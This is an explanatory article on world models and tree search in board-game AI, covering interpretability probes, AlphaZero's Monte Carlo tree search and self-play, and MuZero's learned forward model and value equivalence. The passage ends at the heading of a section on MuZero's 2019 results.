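# Learned World Models and Tree Search in Go, Chess and Othello

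## What a world model is in a board game

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a part of a program that represents the world the program acts in. Two research communities use the term differently. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, a world model predicts the results of actions. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, it is a description of the current situation that researchers can read from a network's internal numbers. Board games suit both kinds of research because their rules determine the exact situation and the effect of every move, so a short program can check claims about what a network has learned. Most of the work uses Go, chess and Othello.

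### The three games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid, or passing. Under the American Go Association's *Concise Rules of Go* (1991), touching stones of one colour form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A string that loses its last liberty is removed from the board. After two passes, the players count their score. One common method counts each player's remaining stones and the empty points they surround. In *The game of Go*, John Tromp and Bill Taylor reduce a move to three steps: colouring an empty point, clearing all opposing stones that have no liberties, then clearing any of the player's own stones that have none.

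Captures make a Go position hard to track. One stone can remove a string that runs across the board, and whether that string still has a liberty may depend on a point far from the stone. Players can later refill the emptied points, so a list of moves does not directly show where stones now stand. The Tromp-Taylor rules also forbid any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board, so two identical boards can allow different moves if their histories differ.

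Chess gives each side sixteen pieces of six kinds, each with its own way of moving. A player wins by attacking the enemy king so that no legal move can save it. Two rules make the game harder to track because they depend on earlier moves. A player may castle, moving the king two squares towards a rook and putting that rook on the square the king has just crossed, only if neither piece has moved. And when a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it "en passant" on the next move only, as though it had advanced one square. The sample game in the Laws of Chess of the international federation, FIDE (2022), contains such a capture. After Black's fifth move, a white pawn stands on e5 and a black pawn has just moved from d7 to d5, so White may capture it by moving to d6. If the black pawn had reached d5 in two single steps, the board would look the same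 but the capture would be illegal. FIDE therefore treats two positions as the same only if the same player is to move, the same pieces stand on the same squares and the possible moves are the same. The *board state* is everything about a position that determines which moves are legal and what they do.

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that it traps a straight row of enemy discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then flip. A player who cannot do this loses the turn, and the majority colour at the end wins. Discs never leave the board, so the list of moves shows at once which squares are full. Their colours are another matter. In the sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black opens on C4, which flips the white disc on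 D4 to black. White answers on C3 and flips it back, giving this position with Black to move:

```
    A B C D E F G H
3   . . W . . . . .
4   . . B W B . . .
5   . . . B W . . .
```

The disc on D4 now sits between two black discs but stays white, because only discs in line with the one just placed can flip. If Black plays D3 next, the D4 disc turns black again. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and the only way to know its current colour is to track the flips.

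### Searching ahead, and what a network adds

A move is only as good as the opponent's best reply to it, which is why players look ahead. Write $f(s,m)$ for the board state that follows when a player makes move $m$ in state $s$. Let $V(s)$ be the result under perfect play, seen from the side to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Then

$$V(s) = \max_m \left[-V(f(s,m))\right]$$

with a minus sign because the opponent moves next. The rules supply $V$ only for finished games, so an exact answer requires following lines of play all the way to the end.

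Searching every line of play is infeasible in chess and Go. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, which makes some $10^{123}$ possible lines. Go, with about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, has around $10^{360}$. Storing an answer for each position is also infeasible because there are too many positions. *Number of legal 19X19 positions computed* (2016), a post on a Go forum, gives Tromp's exact count for the full-size Go board, which is about $2.08 \times 10^{170}$. Othello is much smaller, with roughly $10^{58}$ games and $10^{28}$ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computer that perfect play from the opening position ends in a draw, but the proof required a supercomputer and a search method that abandons a branch once it can no longer affect the answer.

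Practical programs therefore look at a few promising moves and stop well before the end of the game. Both shortcuts call for judgement, and neural networks now supply it. A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. In the notation of Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, slightly simplified, layer $j$ computes

$$x_j = \sigma(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j)$$

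where $x_{j-1}$ is the list of numbers from the layer before, $W_j$ and $b_j$ hold the weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers $x_j$ that come out for a given input are the layer's *activations*. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the last layer's output comes close to the desired one. Nobody tells the layers in between what to compute.

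The two outputs that matter for games are the *policy*, which gives a probability for each possible move, and the *value*, which predicts the result of the game. A search can use the policy to skip unlikely moves and the value to stop before the end of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used separate policy and value networks, but many later systems draw both outputs from a single network. A policy doesn't have to favor strong moves. In the Othello position above, Black has four legal moves, C2, D3, E6 and F5, and the correct policy for a network trained on games of random legal moves gives each a probability of one quarter.

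### Two senses of "world model"

The function $f$ in the search formula is a model in the reinforcement-learning sense, a *forward model* that takes a state and a move and returns the next state. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes such a model as having one part that compresses what the program observes into a state and another that predicts how the state changes with each action. A programmer can write $f$ from the rules, or a network can learn it.

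The interpretability sense asks for less in one way and more in another. A *world representation* is internal activity from which the board state can be recovered. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define it precisely and deliberately leave the effects of actions out. Suppose a game $w$ reaches a network as some input $\alpha(w)$, such as a list of moves, and the first layers turn that input into activations $f_1(\alpha(w))$. The activations contain a model of the board if there is a simple function $g$ with

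$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is the actual board. Reading the activations and looking at the board must give the same answer, at least to a good approximation. The word "simple" carries much of the weight, because a complicated enough $g$ could work the board out by itself.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) explicitly separates the two senses of "world model", and its definition of a game shows how they relate. A game has a starting board, a rule that lists the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that turns a board and a move into the next board. The update rule is a forward model, and applying it move after move yields the present board. A network with a world representation has also computed the present board, but perhaps by a different method.

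The position after C4 and C3 shows how the two can come apart. Imagine a network that receives those two moves and must say only how many discs each side has. To be right across many games it needs the colours, and D4 may well be readable as white in its activations. But it contains no function that takes the move D3 and returns a board with D4 black. (A person could add D3 to the list, run the network again and read off the new board. That person would then have a forward model, built out of repeated calls to the network. The network makes no such calls in giving its own answer.)

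A program could store the position as the text "C4 C3". Given the move D3, it would return "C4 C3 D3" and look up the legal replies in a huge table. It would be a perfect forward model, but it would not store the colour of the disc on D4, which could only be found by replaying the game. Li and colleagues use a similar table, for tic-tac-toe, to argue that perfect prediction alone is not enough to call a system a world model. They also point out that the learned world models of reinforcement learning need not contain a world model as they define it.

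Definitions of a world model vary. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale, due to Jacob Andreas, that runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets) to a full simulator. Each can be used to answer more kinds of question than the one before it. A world representation is a map on this scale. It can be used to find the colour of D4, but not to work out what would happen if Black played D3.

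The difference between a coherent model and a bundle of shortcuts matters most when conditions change. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan without a coherent internal street map. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers look for a world representation by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts one fact about the board from the activations. A linear probe for the square D4 computes three weighted sums of the activations, one each for empty, black and white, and predicts the state with the largest sum. If a probe trained on some games does well on others, the activations contain the information in an accessible form.

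A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. After the Othello moves C4 and C3, 58 of the 64 squares are empty, so a probe that always answers "empty" scores over 90 per cent. A fairer baseline is a probe on the same network before training, when its weights are still random. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies of language networks in which probes recovered significant information even from random features. This can happen because random layers may preserve information about their input even as they scramble it. It is especially likely when the probe only has to tell full squares from empty ones in Othello, because a square is full exactly when it is one of the four in the centre or its name occurs in the move list. Only the margin of the trained network over the untrained one is evidence of learning. Similarly, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only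 if no function as simple as the probe can read it directly from the input. They also require that it not follow trivially from the output, as it would if the network were trained to print the board.

A probe can also compute the board itself instead of finding it in the activations. Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the activations might hold only a compressed move list, which a sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe could learn to turn into a board. Belinkov describes a check, due to Hewitt and Liang, in which the labels are shuffled so that a probe can succeed only by memorising, and its score on the shuffled task is subtracted from its score on the real one. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes where they work.

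None of this shows that the network *uses* what the probe finds. One part of the activations could encode the board without affecting the part that produces the output. Belinkov cites work in which probes have actually recovered a property that the networks had no use for in their training task.

In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected if the network uses the supposed representation. Chawla and colleagues, following earlier Othello work, replace the activations $h$ with $h + \gamma w$, where $w$ is the direction their probe associates with the desired content of a square and $\gamma$ sets the size of the change. Suppose we used this method to make D4 read as black in the position above. On the altered board, D3 is no longer legal, since there is no white disc on D4 to trap, while B2 and F6 become legal. If the network uses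 its representation of the board, it should lower the probability of D3 and raise the probabilities of B2 and F6. No real game reaches this altered board, so the network cannot get the answer from memorized games.

The result can also be mixed, with the network dropping D3 but not adding B2 or F6. This could happen because the network uses the representation for only part of its work and relies on shortcuts for the rest, or because the edit missed a copy of the same information in another layer. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish a world model that fully determines the output from one that affects only some aspect of it, and they expect most networks to have the weaker kind.

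### What does the system receive?

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates *observation*, what a system receives, from *state* and *dynamics*. For board games, the observation is the first thing to establish, because the same probe result can be remarkable or worthless depending on what the system receives.

Some systems receive the true board at every step of their search. AlphaZero, for example, has the exact rules and can compute the board after any imagined move, so it doesn't need to learn a forward model or a way to track the game. Others receive only the present board. Finding that board in their activations reveals little, because it may have been copied from the input, so it is more informative to test whether they also represent future boards. MuZero, which learns its own forward model, must predict the consequences of each imagined move without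 access to the rules. Still others, like Othello-GPT, receive only a list of moves and must compute even the current colour of the disc on D4. If a linear probe can find that colour in the trained network's activations but not in an untrained network's, this is evidence that the network has learned to compute it.

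## AlphaZero: tree search with the rules supplied

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, shogi and Go. It searches through future moves using the exact rules of the game, and a neural network judges the positions it reaches. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in 2017. The network learns only from games that the program plays against itself, a method known as *self-play*. (Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which a player can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.)

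### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind first trained the policy network of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, to predict the moves of strong human Go players, then improved it through self-play. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1, and in 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie 3–0. AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017, learned without human games. It started from random weights, used a single network for both policy and value, and won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

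AlphaGo Zero still relied on some features specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change the problem, so each position could serve as eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped using these symmetries and changed the value from the probability of winning to the expected result, to account for draws. They also simplified training by continually updating a single network, whereas AlphaGo Zero had replaced the network that generated its games only when a newer one won 55% of the games in a test match.

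DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, apart from the scale of some random noise. But it trained a separate network for each game, and the skill doesn't transfer between them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

### One simulation

AlphaZero's search method is *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS). The tree starts with only the current position as its root. Each *simulation* follows a path down from the root, adds one new position at the bottom and passes an evaluation of that position back up the path. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs that evaluated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero evaluates positions with its network instead.

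A simulation has four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. In selection, the program takes the move $a$ from position $s$ that has the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that took move $a$ from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average value those simulations returned, from the perspective of the player to move at $s$. $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network's policy assigns to $a$. A policy used in this way is called a *prior*. The sum runs over all legal moves $b$ from $s$, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), which introduced the Go program KataGo, uses this rule with $c = 1.1$.

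The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits. This term shrinks when a simulation takes the move and grows slowly when simulations go elsewhere, so a low prior delays a move but doesn't rule it out unless the prior is exactly zero.

The program repeats the selection at each position on the way down, choosing for White and Black in turn, until it picks a move whose resulting position is not yet in the tree. In the expansion step, it computes the exact board with the forward model $f(s,a)$, which is ordinary code for the rules of the game, and adds that position to the tree. The network then evaluates the board, returning priors for the available moves and a value $v$ between −1 and +1. If the game has ended, the program uses the result given by the rules instead of the network's output.

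Backup carries the value up the path. Suppose Black is to move in the new position and $v = +0.4$, which is good for Black. The White move that led there receives −0.4, the Black move before it +0.4, and so on up to the root. For each move on the path, the program adds one to $N$ and includes the value that move received in its average $Q$.

The exact formula for $V(s)$ uses only the best move, whereas the search takes an average. This average still drifts towards the value of the best line found, because visits concentrate on the moves that score well. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging also has an advantage, because a network's errors tend to cancel over many positions. *Alpha-beta search*, the standard method in chess programs for decades, skips branches that cannot change the answer but takes the best move at every position, so it can pass the largest error up to the root.

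### A search that overrules the prior

Suppose the root has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let $c = 1.25$ and count $Q$ as 0 for a move without visits. Before the first simulation every score is zero, and the tie goes to the highest prior, A. The network dislikes the position after A, and the simulation returns −0.2. The next two simulations both choose B and return +0.4 and +0.2:

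| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move chosen | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.13 | B | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.18 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.22 | B | |

Before the third simulation, A and B have one visit each, so the square root is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The scores are

$$A: -0.2 + 1.25 \times 0.6 \times \tfrac{1.41}{2} \approx 0.33$$
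$$B: 0.4 + 1.25 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{1.41}{2} \approx 0.67$$
$$C: 0 + 1.25 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1.41}{1} \approx 0.18$$

After the third simulation, B's average falls to 0.3 and its visit count rises to two. The square root of the total visit count, now three, is about 1.73, and the scores become 0.45, 0.52 and 0.22. The search therefore selects B again, although B's prior is only half of A's.

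A's score has risen from 0.33 to 0.45 without another visit, and it will reach 0.55 before the fifth simulation. B's score can exceed that only if the fourth simulation returns about +0.49 or better. Otherwise the search goes back to A and tests whether its first evaluation was too low.

Giving an unvisited move a value of 0 is a convention that affects how soon the search tries new moves. KataGo instead starts from the parent position's value and subtracts an amount that grows with the total prior probability of the moves already visited.

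Human players have to correct first impressions in the same way. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, shows a position with equal material in which White seems at first to have a small edge. White can sacrifice a bishop on h7 and then check with a knight on g5. Working through Black's replies shows that White either checkmates or wins material, so the first assessment was far too low.

### Learning from self-play

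In training, AlphaZero plays both sides and runs 800 simulations for every move. To vary the games, it picks a move at random, in proportion to the visits each one received at the root. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root so that the search sometimes looks at moves the network rated low. In a match, it plays the most-visited move. Visit counts are a safer guide than average values because one lucky evaluation can give a barely explored move a high average. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the same most-visited rule in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's design.

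Each position from a finished game becomes a training example with two targets. The policy target $\pi$ is the share of visits that each move received. The value target $z$ is the result of the game for the side to move: +1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $p$ and $v$ are the network's policy and value for the position. The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The second is smallest when the policy matches the visit shares, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large.

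In the example above, if the search stopped after four simulations, the visit shares would be 0.25, 0.75 and 0. Training would push the network's policy for that position from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards those shares. The next search from a similar position would then start with B and could spend its simulations on later positions in that line. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) describes the process as repeatedly combining a network with search to build a stronger player, then training the network to imitate that player.

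Visit shares are a sensible training target because of how the selection rule distributes visits. If every move had the same $Q$, the scores would balance when $P(s,a)/(1+N(s,a))$ was equal for all moves, so visits would be roughly proportional to the priors. A search that found no difference between the moves would therefore barely change the policy. Noise distorts the target slightly because it sends visits to bad moves, which the network then learns to imitate. To reduce this effect, Wu subtracts visits that the normal rule would not have made, then uses the remaining counts for training.

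At the start, the network's weights are random, so its evaluations are worthless. The first reliable information comes from the ends of games, where the rules determine who has won. The network learns to evaluate positions near the end, and searches from earlier positions can then use those evaluations.

The value target is a weaker training signal than the policy target. A game supplies a policy target for every searched position but only one result, and a blunder fifty moves after a position may decide that result. Wu eased the problem by running a full search on only a quarter of the turns and a much smaller one on the rest, which produces more games for the same computing time. KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end. If it loses a game because it misjudged one corner, this extra target shows where the error was, whereas the network would need many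 games to learn that from results alone.

AlphaZero trained quickly because DeepMind had a great deal of hardware. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. The chess run produced 44 million games in nine hours, and the Go run produced 21 million in 34 hours. Wu estimates that the Go run used about 41 chip-years. KataGo's main run used about 1.4 years of graphics-processor time and surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which had used about 74 years.

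### The published matches

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches of chess, shogi and Go, with one minute per move. Its opponents were the champion program Stockfish in chess, the champion program Elmo in shogi, and a version of AlphaGo Zero in Go.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
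| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

These margins convert to Elo, a rating scale on which a player who leads by $d$ points is expected to score $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game, with a draw worth half a point. AlphaZero's 64% score in chess corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, its 91% in shogi to about 400, and its 60% in Go to about 70.

AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 positions per second in chess, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and 40,000 in shogi, compared with Elmo's 35 million. It also gained more from extra thinking time than either opponent. These results were surprising because alpha-beta search was commonly believed to be better suited to chess and shogi.

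The chess match was an imperfect test. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, and with a fixed minute per move it could not save time for difficult decisions. The 2018 journal version addressed most of these problems with a longer match under conditions closer to a tournament's. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. The Go result is more modest than it looks, because AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and did not face the stronger version that DeepMind trained for far longer.

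### The method in 2026

The open-source projects KataGo and Leela Chess Zero continue the method. KataGo's training site lists more than 95 million self-play games since November 2020, most of them computed on volunteers' machines. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they are a poor guide to KataGo's strength against other opponents.

A match in July 2026 offers a better one. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo with a handicap of two stones, which gave him two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. People can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains. Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values the two stones at about 17 points. It adds that KataGo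 had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours. Even so, the result was unexpected: 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo as saying that KataGo had previously dominated professionals at this handicap. Three games are too few to fix the gap precisely, but two stones looks like a fair estimate under those time limits. (KataGo also has specific blind spots that far weaker players can exploit, a matter for the discussion of Go networks.)

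Leela Chess Zero won the main final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and 2020. It has since switched to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Monroe and colleagues compared a transformer with an older network of similar size inside the same search, over 2,000 games at three time limits, and found that the transformer was more than 100 Elo stronger. Stockfish gained about 46 Elo in the fourteen months between versions 16 and 17. Transformer versions of Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-program knockout and won two other tournaments with about 40 entrants each.

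Stockfish is still the stronger program on the rating lists. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on 19 April 2026. With a 208-point lead, Stockfish would be expected to score about 77% against Leela. Knockouts and short tournaments involve few games between any two programs, so the lists are probably better evidence of strength. Stockfish 19, released later in 2026, gained up to 44 rating points over the previous version.

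This counts only partly against AlphaZero's approach, because Stockfish kept alpha-beta search but replaced its handwritten evaluation with a small neural network. The network is fast enough for the program to search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, according to the release notes for Stockfish 18. Learned evaluation is now standard in top chess programs, but the choice of search method remains open.

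### What the rules supply

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as its forward model, so its network only has to learn to judge positions and moves. According to Silver and colleagues, the program also uses the rules to detect the end of a game, to score it, and to determine the format of the network's inputs and outputs.

The input gives the network nearly everything about the board directly. In chess, it consists of 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. Most show where each kind of piece stands now and where it stood in the seven preceding positions. Others give castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress. No grid marks a possible en passant capture, but the network can infer it from the previous position.

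AlphaZero also applies the rules to the network's output. The network assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest. A network could put much of its raw probability on illegal moves and still play extremely well, as long as it ranked the legal ones well, so AlphaZero's strength isn't evidence that its network has learned how the pieces move.

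Exact rules also limit what can go wrong in the search. Even twenty moves deep, the pieces are exactly where those moves would put them. The program may still misjudge that position or miss an important line, but more simulations can often fix either problem. An error in the forward model, by contrast, would carry into every later position in the line. MuZero has this risk because it replaces the rules inside the search with a learned model.

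## MuZero: tree search with a learned model

MuZero is a DeepMind program that searches like AlphaZero but without built-in rules of the game. It learns a forward model from its own games and uses that model to predict where each move it considers would lead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it from scratch on each of Go, chess, shogi and 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console. A learned model is useful for the video games because no short list of rules predicts the next screen. Board games are a good test of the learned model because their exact rules are available and take little compute to run, so MuZero's results can be compared with those of AlphaZero, which uses almost the same search with a perfect forward model.

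### The three functions

MuZero consists of three neural networks that train together. The *representation function* $h$ turns what the program observes into a *latent state*, a vector of numbers that stands for the position. The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a latent state and a move and returns the next latent state, along with a predicted reward. The *prediction function* $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value:

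$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The superscript counts imagined moves from the present position, so $s^0$ is the root of the search tree. The forward model, written $f$ in the search formulas of earlier sections, is $g$ here. The reward is the number of points a move scores. It matters in Atari, but board games have no points before the end.

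In Go and shogi, $h$ receives the last eight boards as its observation. In chess it receives the last 100, because players can claim a draw after fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move, and eight boards would not show how close that is. Since the observation includes the present position, MuZero has to work out only the future ones. Its latent state for chess is an 8×8 grid with 256 numbers on each square, about 16,000 in all.

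A move enters $g$ as a few more grids of the same size. In chess, they mark the square a piece leaves, the square it reaches and any promotion. In the en passant capture from the FIDE sample game, a white pawn goes from e5 to d6. The grids mark those two squares but not d5, where the captured black pawn stood. A Go move is a single 1 on an otherwise empty grid, even if it captures twenty stones. $g$ has to learn any such side effects that matter to the game.

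### A simulation three moves deep

The Othello position after C4 and C3 makes a convenient root. (DeepMind did not train MuZero on Othello, but later researchers did.) Black is to move, and the search is following the line D3, E3, F2. AlphaZero and MuZero would build it like this:

| Move | AlphaZero runs the rules | MuZero runs its network |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The true board | $s^0 = h(\text{recent boards})$ |
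| Black D3 | D4 turns black | $s^1 = g(s^0, \text{D3})$ |
| White E3 | D3 and E4 turn white | $s^2 = g(s^1, \text{E3})$ |
| Black F2 | E3 turns black | $s^3 = g(s^2, \text{F2})$ |

Suppose earlier simulations have added the positions after D3 and after E3. The new simulation uses the selection formula to choose those two moves, reaching the stored states $s^1$ and $s^2$. It then chooses F2, whose resulting position is not yet in the tree. AlphaZero would now place the disc, flip E3, list White's legal replies and check whether the game was over. MuZero instead calls $g$ once to get $s^3$ and $f$ once to get a policy and a value, then passes the value back up the path as AlphaZero does.

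Written out in full, the new latent state is

$$s^3 = g(g(g(h(o), \text{D3}), \text{E3}), \text{F2})$$

Applying a learned forward model to its own output in this way is called *unrolling*. Errors in one predicted state carry over into the next. F2 is legal only because the first move in the line flipped D4 to black. If $s^1$ doesn't encode that flip, nothing later in the line can correct it, because MuZero doesn't receive a real board position again until it has made a real move.

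MuZero keeps AlphaZero's selection formula, with the same constants in board games. It also rescales the average values using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far, because Atari scores have no fixed range.

### Illegal moves and finished games

MuZero still relies on the real game for the list of legal moves at the root, where it sets the prior of every other move to zero. The real game also determines when play ends and who has won. Inside the tree, MuZero has none of this information, and the appendix of Schrittwieser and colleagues explains how it manages without it.

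MuZero's policy learns to avoid illegal moves. Its training targets are each move's share of the visits in searches from real positions. The program excludes illegal moves at those positions before searching, so their target is always zero. The network soon gives them almost no probability, but a low prior only delays a move's selection. In a long search MuZero can in principle still follow an illegal move, and $g$ will return a latent state for it even though training never included such a case.

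When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, it stops there and uses the true result. MuZero has no test for checkmate inside the tree, so it uses the value $f$ predicts and may go on to search moves after the end of the game. During training, the program treats a finished game as a state that never changes, whatever moves follow, and $f$ learns to keep predicting the same result. If it learns this well, the extra moves do no harm, though MuZero's value for a finished game is still an estimate.

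### The loss

Training starts from a random position in a stored game. MuZero encodes that position with $h$ and unrolls $g$ for $K = 5$ steps, feeding in the five moves that the players actually made. At the starting position and after each step it compares its predictions with what happened in the game:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

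The first term compares the predicted reward $r^k$ with the observed reward $u_{t+k}$, and DeepMind drops it for board games. The second is the squared error between the predicted value and the final result of the game, $z_{t+k}$, as in AlphaZero. The third compares the policy $p^k$ with $\pi_{t+k}$, the visit shares from the search that the program ran at that later position in the real game. The last term keeps the weights small.

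For $k = 0$ this is AlphaZero's loss. The other five steps train the forward model. Suppose White lost a queen on the second of the five moves. The game's result and the visit shares from then on will usually reflect the missing queen, so a latent state that still implied a queen would lead to bad predictions at steps two to five. Training would then adjust $f$, every use of $g$ along the way, and $h$. To keep the later steps from dominating, DeepMind scales down each step's contribution and halves the gradient each time it passes back through $g$.

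No term in the loss compares the latent state $s^k$ with the board or with $h(o_{t+k})$, the latent state that MuZero would compute from the later position itself. Many learned world models contain a decoder that rebuilds the observation from the latent state, as does the general scheme in Oh's *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), but MuZero has none. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies the same approach in linear control systems, where proofs are easier, and treats this indirect way of learning the dynamics as one of the approach's defining features.

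MuZero's training loss has no term for reconstructing observations, and adding one seems to change little. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained a version of MuZero with this term. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the program behaved much as before.

MuZero is trained to predict good moves and results up to five moves ahead. Learning the rules is one way to do that, but it may not be the easiest. Researchers sometimes claim more than this training loss warrants. For example, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) write in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that MuZero essentially learns the rules of Go, chess and shogi.

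### Value equivalence

Why should a model that can ignore the board be good enough for planning? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise answer. Let $\pi$ be a way of choosing moves and $v$ a function that gives each state a number. One step of planning replaces $v$ with

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

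where $A$ is the move that $\pi$ picks, $S'$ is the state that follows and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. This is called a Bellman update. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates for all of them. The models may disagree about which state comes next, as long as the numbers agree. (The theory covers a single player. In a two-player game the value also changes sign after each move.)

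A small chess position shows what information a planner can discard. White has a king on g1, a queen on h6 and a pawn on f6. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on a7, f7 and h7. Black is to move and has three legal moves: pawn to a6, pawn to a5 and king to h8. White answers each with queen to g7, checkmate.

A forward model could return the same latent state for a6 and a5. From this state, $f$ predicts queen to g7 and a value of +1 for White. The search passes back −1 for both of Black's pawn moves, as it would with the true rules, so merging the two positions does not harm the planning. The forward model is therefore usable, but its representation of the world is incomplete, because no probe could recover the a-pawn's square from the latent state.

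The merger is safe only because White takes the mate. If White wandered off with the queen instead, the game would continue and the position of the pawn might decide it. A planner that had to evaluate such lines correctly would need to keep the two positions apart. This is why the definition refers to a set of policies. With more policies and functions, fewer models qualify. Grimm and colleagues bound how fast the choice narrows. In a world with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ moves, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most

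$$|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$$

free dimensions in the choice of transition model. With every policy and every function included, only the exact model is left.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) show in *Proper Value Equivalence* that a model can be good enough for all planning purposes without being a perfect copy of the game. They consider only functions that are the true values of some policy, since a planner has no use for the rest. Many different models can then satisfy the value equivalence condition even when it covers every policy, and a policy that is optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the real environment. The models can treat irrelevant features, such as the background of an image, in any way. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error by this standard, so reducing the loss lowers the limit on that error.

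The guarantee is weaker for MuZero than it sounds. It requires correct values for every deterministic policy, and Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out a single policy can break the guarantee if that policy is the only optimal one. MuZero trains on the moves from its own games. A strong move that it never tries may lead to a latent state with the wrong value, and nothing would then lead the search to try it.

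### The 2019 results

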